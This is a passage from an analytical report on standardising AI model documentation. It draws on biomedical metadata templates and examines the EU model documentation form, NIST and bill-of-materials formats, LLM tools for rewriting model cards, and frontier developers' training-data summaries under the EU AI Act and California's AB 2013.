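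The answer key is a bigger problem. Sundaram and colleagues had no expert list of the right tissues, so they wrote simple rules. For example, if the original tissue field contained the word "lung", the right answer was lung. Searching that field for "lung" would therefore have found every lung record in the key, with no template or language model. The key also missed some correct answers, such as when the tissue appeared only in a record's description, so GPT-4 was marked wrong for finding them.

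So the rise from 18% to 63% shows how much standard terms help a very crude search. A better search engine can find some of the missed records without standard terms. ClinicalTrials.gov, for instance, adds seven synonyms when somebody searches for "cancer". But the synonyms work only on its own site, and the varied terms remain in the data people download. Standard values are still useful to anyone who wants to count or combine records, though this study doesn't measure that benefit.

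### Newer models

GPT-4 is several generations old, and a newer model might apply the vocabularies correctly without a template. The Stanford group tested this with GPT-5.6-Terra in *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent* (Hardi, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026), using 839 old records from HuBMAP, the cell-mapping consortium. A biologist had standardised these records by hand, so this study had much better reference answers.

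When the prompt listed only the names of the template's fields and vocabularies, 56% of the values that the model entered matched the biologist's. That rose to 93% when the model could fetch the full template and look up terms in BioPortal. The gap was widest for ontology terms, where matches rose from 36% to 92%. So even a much newer model couldn't reliably recall the exact terms that a community had chosen.

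For ordinary fields, the template alone worked as well as the template and lookup together. For ontology terms, the model reached 60% with the template alone, 80% with the lookup alone and 92% with both.

About two thirds of the model's remaining disagreements with the biologist were fields it left blank, as instructed when it could find no valid value. In 75 distinct cases the answer wasn't in the old record, and the biologist had needed a protocol or a product catalogue to find it. In others the biologist had kept a value that broke the template's rules. Hardi and colleagues tested one consortium's records, and they work on CEDAR, so this is a replication by the same group rather than an independent one.

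An independent team has had good results without CEDAR. In *Context-aware LLM extraction and controlled-vocabulary normalization of GEO transcriptomic sample metadata*, Szczepaniak and Wren (2026) ran a language model on their own computers to label 804,427 human samples from GEO, then linked the labels to MeSH and a catalogue of cell lines. On a hand-labelled set of samples, the model got the tissue right 99.67% of the time and the disease or other condition right 95% of the time. The agreed vocabulary therefore seems to matter more than the template software.

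Given these results, authors have less need to fill in every field themselves. A model could probably already turn much of a system card into a structured record, but it couldn't recover facts the developer left out, just as Hardi's model couldn't recover details that appeared only in the product catalogue.

### Which of these conditions do frontier developers share?

CEDAR's adoption figures are respectable but modest. Musen and colleagues count thousands of registered users and templates, about 150,000 completed records, and 137 groups that use the software. That is roughly 32 records per template. The CEDAR count probably misses records that people make with its tools on other sites. By comparison, BioSample alone had 6.6 million records in 2017. Most areas of science still have no metadata standards of their own.

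The groups that use templates heavily often have a funder that encourages or requires it. HEAL, a US programme of more than a thousand projects on pain and addiction, trains its researchers to use CEDAR. ZonMw, the Dutch health research funder, often requires scientists to commit to a metadata standard before it funds them. Frontier developers don't depend on grants, so no funder can pressure them in this way. The closest equivalent is a legal duty, such as those that apply to trial sponsors or that require listed companies to publish their accounts.

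Developers also lack a repository that can reject bad records, since they publish cards on their own websites. This looks like the easiest condition to meet. The software exists, and a person could also read every record, because there are few frontier models compared with the millions of tissue samples.

AI developers are describing something that is only partly stable. A frozen lung sample will still be lung in ten years, and anatomists rarely rename the organs. A released model's weights can be just as fixed, as can facts such as its release date. But the safeguards around the weights can differ, as with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and the tests change much faster than anatomy does.

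The largest difference between biologists and AI companies is their motive to withhold information. A biologist gains nothing from filling in a tissue field vaguely, and most of the bad values in BioSample seem to result from haste or a badly designed form. AI companies often withhold information on purpose, and Wan and colleagues found that training data and computing power were among the least disclosed topics.

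Drug companies also have secrets, but once the law required basic facts about their trials and software checked the entries, they supplied those facts at least as fully as a public agency did. Many sponsors still didn't post their results. Frontier developers would probably behave similarly. A mandatory template with proper checks could get them to state a licence or a knowledge cutoff in a standard form, but it would be less likely to get them to report test results, and less likely still to disclose the contents of a training set.

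## Can a template standardise the descriptive part of a model card?

The descriptive part of a model card is everything except the test results: the model's name and version, release date, inputs and outputs, licence, the computing power and energy used to train it, its intended uses, and its known limits. Most of these facts stay true after release, which makes dates, sizes and licences easy to put into a template. Intended uses and known limits fit much less well. Every field also depends on knowing exactly which model the record describes, and current templates handle that badly.

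### Which fields can take a standard answer

In *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) identified 217 fields that a template could use, drawn from the documentation of 240 popular open-source AI projects. They merged different names for the same thing, such as "model_title" and "display_name", and split fields that held several facts. One person did the coding, so another coder might have arrived at a different number. Still, agreeing on field names looks tedious rather than difficult, while agreeing on what to enter in each field is harder.

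| Field | Standard answer | What developers would still have to agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | A date | Whether a limited preview counts |
| Parameter count | A number | Whether to count all parameters or only those active at one time |
| Inputs and outputs | Text, images, audio or video | Very little |
| Licence | An identifier from an existing list, or a link | How to classify a company's own terms |
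| Training compute | A number of arithmetic operations | Which stages of training to include |
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours | Whether to include cooling |
| Architecture | A term, but from no agreed list | Which differences in design matter |
| Intended and excluded uses | Terms, but from no agreed list | How finely to divide uses, and how to record conditions |
| Known limits | Prose | Where to put it |

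A list of broad architecture terms would give readers very little information, because almost every frontier model is some kind of transformer, the standard design for language models. More specific terms would give readers more information, but someone would have to define them and keep adding new ones.

Known limits should probably stay as prose. A buyer needs to know when the model makes things up and about what, and a standard term such as "hallucinations" would be no more informative than the bare mention in Google's card for Gemini 3.6 Flash. A prose field in the template would still put this description in the same place on every card.

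### The EU's form, field by field

The closest thing to an official template is the *Model Documentation Form* in the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must record all the information listed in the form, but they do not have to use the form itself.

The information goes to three audiences: the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the EU; national authorities; and downstream providers, the companies that build a model into their own products. Leaving aside the fields on training data, these are the main ones:

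| Field | Kind of answer | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's legal name | Text | All three |
| Model name | A unique identifier and a list of the public versions covered | All three |
| Proof of authenticity | For example, a hash (a digital fingerprint of a file) or a service's web address | AI Office, national authorities |
| Release dates, worldwide and in the EU | Dates | All three |
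| Earlier models it builds on | Names and versions | All three |
| Architecture | Prose, about 20 words | All three |
| Design specifications | Prose, about 100 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Inputs and outputs | Tick boxes, plus "other" | All three |
| Parameter count, exact | Number with two significant figures | AI Office |
| Parameter count, approximate | One of eight ranges | National authorities, downstream providers |
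| Distribution channels | List | All three, with access levels only for the authorities |
| Licence | Link | AI Office, national authorities |
| Type of licence | Prose | Downstream providers |
| Acceptable use policy | Link or copy | All three |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Prose, about 200 words | All three |
| Suitable or unsuitable kinds of AI system | Prose, up to 300 words | All three |
| Integration, hardware and software needs | Prose, about 100 words each | Downstream providers |
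| Training process, and reasons for the main choices | Prose, about 400 and 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Training time, exact | Days and chip-days | AI Office |
| Training time, approximate | One of four ranges | National authorities |
| Training compute, exact | Number with two significant figures | AI Office |
| Training compute, approximate | Order of magnitude | National authorities |
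| Training energy | Megawatt-hours, or "N/A" if the developer lacks critical data | AI Office, national authorities |
| Compute needed to run the model | Number with two significant figures | AI Office, national authorities |

The paired fields for size, time and compute are clever. The AI Office gets a precise figure and others get a range, presumably because companies treat these numbers as secrets. The ranges are easy to compare but coarse, with every model above a trillion parameters falling into the same one. The form has no rule for rounding training compute, so a developer that used 8 × 10²⁶ operations could report either 10²⁶ or 10²⁷.

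Some of the numbers are less comparable than they look. The AI Act lets the European Commission set methods for measuring training compute and energy. Until it does, developers choose their own methods and describe them in a separate prose field. The compute needed to run a model is the least comparable number, because the developer also picks the task and the hardware. One company might measure the compute used to generate 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and another might measure a different task, but both would enter a number with two significant figures in the same field.

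The field for uses has a similar problem because a developer can list either the uses it intends or the uses it prohibits. If one company lists coding and translation as intended uses and its competitor lists surveillance and medical diagnosis as prohibited ones, both have completed the field correctly, but readers can't compare their answers. Two separate fields would solve this, and it's hard to see a drawback.

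The form has no field for known limits. Downstream providers can request further information they need to understand a model's limitations, and signatories should normally supply it within 14 days. So the information may exist, but each downstream provider has to ask separately, and the answers have no set format.

The form also does little for anyone outside its three audiences. Signatories give downstream providers their portion without being asked, though it contains nothing about compute or energy, while the authorities have to request theirs. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing any of the form, so outside researchers can't see a completed one unless the developer chooses to release it. Other templates could usefully copy the rule that signatories must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market, so the AI Office could later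 find out what a company had recorded at launch.

The European Commission distributes the form as a Word document, which is easy to fill in but won't reject a parameter count that falls outside the range ticked beneath it. Turning the form into a template like those in biology would be a small job, because it already has fields, units and ranges.

### Formats that software can read

Hugging Face already has machine-readable model descriptions on a large scale. A model card there can begin with a block of metadata in which the developer names the model's licence, languages, task and any earlier model it derives from. The site uses these entries for its search filters, but most are optional and many developers leave them out. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tried to use the metadata to exclude derivative models from a sample, but found that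 some cards don't clearly identify the earlier model.

Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, found that 753,881 of the 2,305,649 models on Hugging Face in December 2025, about a third, had no model card. They also looked at 16 cards for models of varying popularity and saw no relation between how elaborate a card's headings were and how often people downloaded the model. The sample is tiny and was judged by eye, but the result fits the pattern in biology, where people did little extra documentation unless someone required it.

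Software companies exchange bills of materials, machine-readable lists of the components in a product, mostly so that customers can check for security flaws and licence problems. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have a section for AI models. SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard with a widely used list of licence identifiers, added an AI profile in version 3.0 in 2024. The profile has separate entries for the energy used in training, fine-tuning and running a model, each with a unit from a short list. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, added a model card section in version 1.5 in 2023.

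Unlike the EU form, these formats let ordinary software check whether a file follows the rules. But a valid file can leave out most of the AI fields, and both formats leave limitations as free text. Some of the lists of allowed values also fit frontier models badly. For example, the CycloneDX 1.5 field for how a model learned accepts only one answer, such as "self-supervised" or "reinforcement-learning", but a frontier developer normally uses both methods on the same model.

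The newest candidate comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in a draft by Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. It is the only one of these templates designed specifically for documents that anyone can read. The model template has eight top-level fields:

- identifying descriptors
- intended use
- usage rights and restrictions
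- design
- training
- evaluation
- maintenance and monitoring
- governance

Only the identifying descriptors are required. Developers can fill any field with free text, structured values or both. A more detailed default profile adds subfields, including two for limitations, but none specifically for training compute or energy. Two developers could therefore follow the standard and still produce documents with very little in common.

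If a document contains information that belongs in a field, the draft does require the developer to put it in that field or refer to it there. Readers would no longer have to search a 200-page card for the licence. Industries and regulators can also write their own profiles, which can make optional fields compulsory, add new fields and specify answer formats. If somebody wrote one for frontier models and developers adopted it, the profile could add most of what is missing.

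A final standard could take a while. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and plans at least one more revision. It will then submit the text to a US committee, which may propose it to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which could change it again. Any standard that results will be voluntary. Amironesei and Dunietz are still considering whether to include an example of a machine-readable document.

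### One name, several models

All of these formats work best when a model's name refers to one fixed model, which is often not the case for frontier models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when users ask Fable 5 about certain sensitive topics, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A record for "Claude Fable 5" with a single parameter count and architecture would still be wrong for some of the answers users received.

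Such arrangements can also affect test scores. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's published results for Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The post attributes the gap to Fable's stricter cybersecurity safeguards interfering with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Developers can change a product without changing its name. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists an earlier update to Fable 5's biology safeguards, which Anthropic made to reduce false alarms. People who tested Fable 5 on biology questions before and after the update may have got different results under the same model name. Users can also change how a model runs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times faster at twice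 the price, and many models have a setting for how long they reason before answering. Some products use a router, software that chooses a model for each query, so users may not know which one they got.

The templates deal with only part of this. The EU form has a field for a hash, which works well for downloadable weights because any change to the file changes the hash. For a model that runs on the company's own servers, the form suggests a web address, but the company can replace the model without changing the address.

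The NIST draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters, and leaves out filters and other surrounding software. By that definition, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model and need one record, with no obvious place to describe how they differ. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that they found no principled way to include some surrounding components without documenting entire systems, and they asked reviewers for suggestions. Oddly, the default profile also requires an identifier for each version of the document but only recommends one for each version of the model.

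A reasonable solution would be to use two linked records. One would list the fixed facts about the weights, such as architecture, parameter count and training compute. The other would describe a configuration that people can use, with its safeguards, default effort setting, any fallback model and the dates when it was available. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would have separate configuration records that point to the same weights, and a change to the safeguards would need a new configuration record. Developers would have more records to maintain, but most would be short.

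### A worked example

Suppose that two invented companies, Alder and Birch, publish these paragraphs about their models:

> We trained Alder 3 with 3.2 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations, counting every stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning. We built it for software development, customer support and scientific research. It should not make medical decisions without a clinician.

> The final pretraining run for Birch Pro took 60 days on 50,000 H100 chips. Birch Pro is a general assistant for professionals. Our usage policy prohibits medical diagnosis, and a qualified person must check any legal work.

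To compare the compute figures, readers have to convert Birch's chips and days into operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that, which gives a total of about 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations. At 30%, the total would be about 8 × 10²⁵, so the order of magnitude depends on a guess about the percentage, which Birch could have replaced with a measurement.

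| Field | Type | Alder 3 | Birch Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number of operations | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Stages included | Terms from a list | All stages | Final pretraining run |
| Source of the figure | Term from a list | Developer's figure | Outside estimate from chip-days |
| Intended uses | Terms from a list | Software development, customer support, scientific research | General assistance |
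| Excluded uses | Terms from a list | None | Medical diagnosis |
| Uses that need human review | Terms from a list | Medical decisions | Legal work |
| Original wording | Text | The paragraph above | The paragraph above |

The compute figures are now in the same unit, but the next two fields show why readers shouldn't rank the models on those figures alone. Alder's figure includes reinforcement learning, while Birch's excludes that stage and any failed runs, so Birch may have used far more than a third of Alder's total. A program could leave the two models unranked until Birch supplied a figure for all stages. Without the field for stages, the record would be more misleading than the paragraphs, even though it would be tidier.

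The entries for uses are also easier to search. A hospital looking for help with diagnosis could rule out Birch Pro and see that Alder 3 needs a clinician's involvement. This works only because the template has a separate field for human review. If the template had only "intended" and "excluded", whoever filled in Alder 3's record would have to list a conditional use as either allowed or banned.

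The template captures other details less well. Birch says its assistant is for professionals, but none of the fields for uses can record that. The term "general assistance" is a worse problem. If the vocabulary places software development under it, a search for coding models will find Birch Pro, although Birch never mentioned coding. If it doesn't, the search will miss a model that may be good at coding. Alder says nothing about legal work, and the record can't show whether Alder considered it. The last row keeps the original wording because of these losses.

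### Rewriting cards with a language model

Toma and colleagues tested how well a language model can convert existing model cards, using 48 long English cards from popular Hugging Face models. Their first tool, MCTidy, instructs a language model to move a card's contents into a standard set of sections without adding anything. The sections mostly follow those Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019.

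MCTidy kept most of the information. Toma and colleagues broke each original card into separate facts and checked which ones were kept in the new version. The median card kept 93.8% of its facts, but the worst lost more than half. Only 28 of 1,440 sections contained misplaced material. That count is probably a little low, because the authors reviewed only the sections that a panel of other language models had flagged.

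Made-up content was more common, appearing in 147 sections. It was concentrated in the sections on intended users and ethical considerations, each of which had a problem in 15 of the 48 cards. MCTidy tended to add groups such as "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" when the original had named only some of them, or none. In ten cards, it copied the template's description of what belongs under ethical considerations and presented it as the answer. Dates and licences, which are among the fields that best suit a template, had fewer errors, so they are also among the safer ones to automate.

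The other tool, MCGenie, writes a card from scratch using a model's files and any research paper about it. Toma and colleagues removed the original cards and compared the new ones with them. A panel of language models found no factual errors in 26 of the 48 new cards and a median of one faulty section in the rest. Some of the mistakes came from the developers. The paper and configuration file for OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper large-v3, for example, give different figures for the audio input, and MCGenie used the paper's. A template can't resolve such a conflict, but a validator that compared the two sources would find it.

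These were favourable conditions, since Toma and colleagues had chosen long cards from popular models. Even so, after MCTidy had sorted the cards' contents into sections, 18 of the 48 cards had no date for the model and 19 had nothing about uses to avoid. MCGenie filled some of these gaps from other files, but its output omitted facts that the original cards had included. The number of cards with no licence rose from 14 to 25, and the number with no training datasets rose from 3 to 17, apparently because developers had put those facts only in the cards, which Toma and colleagues had removed. Frontier developers usually release no files for their main models, so a tool like MCGenie would have even less to draw on.

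A language model can also leave a field blank when its sources contain the information. For *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 2,541 sets of documents, each with a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. They asked ten language models to write model cards from the papers alone. The most complete cards, by Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, left out 21% of the fields in the reference model cards. Giving it the other documents as well barely changed the quality scores, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the omissions to its difficulty with long texts rather than a lack of information. The 21% is approximate because language models also wrote the reference cards, and humans checked only a sample. Newer models would probably miss less.

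An empty field in an automatically filled record is therefore ambiguous, because the developer may never have disclosed the fact or the software may have missed it. The sequence archives' fixed list of reasons for missing data would help here too. The software could enter "not found", and the developer could then supply the value or change the entry to "not disclosed". Guessing would be worse, because a plausible number would pass validation. If somebody estimates a model's size from its price and speed, the record should label the result as an outside estimate, as in Birch's case, and leave the developer's own field empty.

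## Can training-data disclosures be put into common terms?

Training data is the only part of frontier documentation for which a government has made a template compulsory. The European Union's AI Act requires any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of the model's training data using the EU's template, even if the model is free and open-source. Model card templates are voluntary, so these summaries are the best available test of whether a compulsory template makes AI companies' disclosures comparable.

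### The European Commission's template

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) came out on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish a summary took effect on 2 August. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty took effect.

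The template covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. Most of its fields take either ticks or prose.

| Part | What the developer must give | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and model | Contact details, versions covered, earlier models, EU release date | Text, links, date |
| Overall data | Whether it includes text, images, audio or video, and how much of each | Ticks, one of three brackets, short description |
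| Overall data | Latest collection date, languages | Month and year, narrative |
| Public datasets | Whether used, types, names of the large ones, description of the rest | Yes or no, ticks, list with links, narrative |
| Commercially licensed data | Whether used, types | Yes or no, ticks |
| Other private datasets | Whether used, types, names if publicly known, description of the rest | Yes or no, ticks, list, narrative |
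| Scraped data | Crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, collection period, kinds of site, main domain names | Yes or no, text, months, narrative, list |
| User data | Whether it came from conversations with the model or from other products, and which | Two yes-or-no answers, narrative, ticks |
| Synthetic (AI-generated) data | Whether used, types, which models made it | Yes or no, ticks, names with links, narrative |
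| Other sources | Whether used, description | Yes or no, narrative |
| Copyright opt-outs | Whether the developer signed the EU's code of practice, what it did to respect opt-outs | Yes or no, narrative |
| Illegal content | Measures to remove it | Narrative |

The template never requires an exact number, and its brackets for quantity are wide. For text, the middle bracket runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in it could have up to 10,000 times as much text as another. Each bracket covers all sources together, so readers can't work out how much of the text was scraped and how much was licensed. According to *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the European think tank Open Future, the Commission adopted the think tank's categories of data source but replaced the exact sizes it had proposed with broad ranges.

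How much a developer must disclose depends on where the data came from. It must name each large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. For data licensed from rights holders, a "yes" and a few ticked boxes are enough, since the rights holders already know about the deal. Under the 3% rule, a developer that used public image datasets but lists no large one must have used at least 34 of them, because 33 datasets of 3% or less add up to 99% at most.

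The field for scraped websites is the most demanding. Developers must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content scraped, while small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. The legal news service MLex covered uncertainty over the rule's scope in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, and the wording seems to allow two readings. It could mean a tenth of all the names, which would be 2 million for a crawler that visited 20 million sites, or it could mean the largest domains that together supplied a tenth of the content, which might be a few dozen. The notice adds to the confusion by describing the answer as a narrative summary, while the template itself requires a list and suggests a downloadable file.

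### The first five summaries

In January 2026, five months after the duty took effect, almost nobody had published a summary. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) used search engines and AI search tools, and checked model repositories, legal pages and technical reports by hand. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summary from any of them. They then turned to an index of open-source models and ended up with five documents.

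The paper's abstract dates this count to 12 January, but the body dates it to 20 January. Five is also a slightly generous count because it includes Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model, which was structured like the template but had no label connecting it to the AI Act. Blankvoort and colleagues included it because readers would probably take it for the summary.

The lack of enforcement probably explains most of the shortage. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* described the training-data passages in the model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 as very brief and similar to those for earlier models. Some summaries may also have been online but overlooked, since there is no fixed place to publish them.

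Blankvoort and colleagues wrote 242 checks to score the documents. A document can earn no marks, half marks or full marks on each check, and more important questions carry more weight. The checks fall under six criteria. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Main faults |
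|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) | Some irrelevant detail |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) | Sent readers to other documents for its public datasets |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) | No contact details for the company, no version information |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) | A missing field on synthetic data, a web page that was hard to save |
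| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) | Missing sections, including user data |

The gap between Phi-4 and the others is too large to be an accident of scoring. The document answered a question about whether Microsoft had used public data by stating that the company "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

Smaller differences in score are less meaningful, because one person scored each summary and a second checked the result instead of scoring it independently. The totals also don't match the paper's stated method of averaging the section scores. SmolLM3's section scores for usefulness average about 70%, but its reported total is 86%. Bielik's average about 83%, but its reported total is 71%. An unstated weighting may be the reason, but a plain average would put Bielik ahead of SmolLM3.

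A high score doesn't always mean that a developer disclosed a lot. For example, Bria trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. The scoring also treats optional fields as compulsory, to reward developers who do more than the minimum, so a summary could comply with the law and still lose marks.

These results show that the template can be filled in. But the best summaries came from small organisations, most of which already highly valued openness about data, so they are a poor guide to what a frontier developer would do.

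The paper's advice to developers is mostly practical. They should follow the template exactly, use its official title, link to the summary from the model's page, keep old versions, and write "not applicable" instead of leaving a field blank. They should also put the answers in the document itself and use links only for extra detail.

Blankvoort and colleagues found that the narrative fields made summaries hard to assess consistently, because developers filled in the same form so differently. They advise the AI Office to add more structured questions, write a guide to what each field should contain, test the fields with the people who need them, and run a central portal with an online form. The Commission had said in its notice that it aimed to provide such a form. CEDAR's developers would probably give similar advice.

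### What changed when enforcement began

Frontier developers began publishing their summaries around the enforcement date. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began and about seven months after the model's release.

By 7 August, Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The latest count on AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* is 80, and the group believes another 46 models need a summary but don't have one. Some of this growth comes from new models, and the group has also had more time to search. Still, the timing suggests that enforcement did a lot to get summaries published, much as it did for missing answers on ClinicalTrials.gov.

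Enforcement has done less for their quality. The percentages below come from AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*.

| Developer | Summary | Transparency | Usefulness | Models without a summary, for example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 66% (C+) | 47% (D+) | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro family | 60% (C+) | 53% (C) | Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash |
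| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 58% (C) | 49% (D+) | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 57% (C) | 51% (C) | None on the list |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 53% (C) | 48% (D+) | None on the list |

The last column is the group's preliminary view, and a developer might disagree. One summary can cover several models if the answers are the same for all of them, and the summary for a version built on an earlier model needs to describe only the additional data. For instance, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna and may believe that it also covers Sol.

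Developers also seem to reuse their answers. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra had matching scores in every section, as did Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Google's answer about copyright opt-outs begins with a sentence that also appears in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Reuse is fine if the facts haven't changed, but it makes the summaries less useful for comparing one model with the next.

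In its August review, the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had listed the websites it scraped. Most named Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that is a standard source of training text, but did not specify which of its many releases they had used. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers these first formal requests on 24 August. Summaries could improve if the requests lead to fines or corrections.

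### OpenAI and Anthropic side by side

The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The companies published them about six weeks apart.

| Field | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | GPT-6 Astra and all later releases "in the model lifecycle" | Claude Opus 5 |
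| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion |
| Audio and video | More than 1 million hours of each | Not applicable |
| Latest collection date | 6 August 2026 | July 2026 |
| Languages | Strong in English, substantial in EU languages | A range, from English and Chinese to Basque and Breton |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face |
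| Commercially licensed data | "Other" | Yes, text and images |
| Other private datasets | Yes, all four types | Yes, text and images |
| Crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
| Scraping period | March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Main domain names | Kinds of site, no names | Kinds of site, no names |
| Conversations with the model | No | Yes |
| Data from other products | Yes | Yes |
| Models that made synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | Kinds of model, no names |
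| Other sources | Data made by staff, vendors and outside professionals | Physical texts that Anthropic acquired |
| Copyright opt-outs | Signed the code; crawler designed to obey site owners' instructions | Signed the code; crawler obeys them "where appropriate" |
| Illegal content | Measures that "may include" filters and classifiers | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking |

This improves on the short passages in the system cards, because a reader can now put eighteen answers side by side in a few minutes. Some are informative, such as Anthropic's disclosure that it used physical texts.

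The size brackets are much less informative. Both companies tick the largest bracket for text and images, and Maynard found in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that xAI does the same for Grok 4.5. Maynard turned the published summaries into a dataset with one row per field, and concludes that the questions about sources often distinguish developers but the size brackets often don't. Two or three more brackets above 10 trillion tokens would help.

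Several of the other differences may not be real. For example, when asked whether they trained on conversations with the model, OpenAI answers "no" and Anthropic answers "yes". But OpenAI lists ChatGPT among the other products whose data it may use. OpenAI probably took "the model" to mean only Astra, which had no users before its release, while Anthropic probably included earlier Claude models. The two companies could be using their users' conversations in much the same way.

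The audio and video answers have a similar problem. OpenAI ticks both types but says some of this material consists of transcripts, captions or metadata. Anthropic marks both as not applicable, yet lists speech-to-text models among the sources of its synthetic data. So a podcast transcript may count as audio at OpenAI and as text at Anthropic. Maynard calls the types of data the clearest distinction in the summaries, but this distinction may depend partly on how a company classifies transcripts.

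Collection dates are hard to compare because they can mean different things. OpenAI's scraping period begins in March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, so it may include another organisation's older collection or reflect the age of the pages rather than when they were collected. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cutoff, January 2025, as the latest collection date. The same document covers a family of models up to Gemini 3.5 Flash but gives only one release date.

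A web form with ordinary validation would have prevented some of these faults. It would have stopped OpenAI from adding a third box to the question about licensed data, which permits only "yes" or "no". It could also have rejected an answer with no domain names, or with no model names in the field for synthetic data. But "yes" and "no" are both valid answers to the question about user conversations, so only a clearer question would have made the two answers comparable.

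### California's list of items

California's AB 2013 also requires training-data disclosures, but it doesn't provide a template. The law applies to developers of generative AI systems available to Californians, with a first deadline of 1 January 2026. It lists twelve items that a developer's "high-level summary" must include. These items match the EU's fields poorly, as shown by a crosswalk, a table that maps the terms in one vocabulary to those in another.

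| AB 2013 item | Nearest EU field | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public and known private datasets | Partial |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | None | None |
| Number of data points, which can be a range | Size brackets | Different units |
| Types of data points | Types of content | Close |
| Whether any data are under copyright, trademark or patent | Descriptions of some datasets | Weak |
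| Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Licensed data, other private datasets | Partial |
| Whether they include personal information | User data, descriptions of some datasets | Weak |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | None | None |
| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Removal of illegal content | Partial |
| Collection period, and whether collection continues | Scraping period, latest collection date | Partial |
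| Dates when the developer first used the datasets | None | None |
| Whether the system uses synthetic data | Synthetic data | Close, though the EU also requires model names |

California's AB 2013 includes some good questions that the EU left out, such as whether the training data contains copyrighted material or personal information. Direct answers to these questions would be easier to compare than descriptions that might not mention either subject. However, AB 2013 doesn't define a "data point", so one company could count documents and another could count tokens. It also doesn't set standard ranges for reporting these counts.

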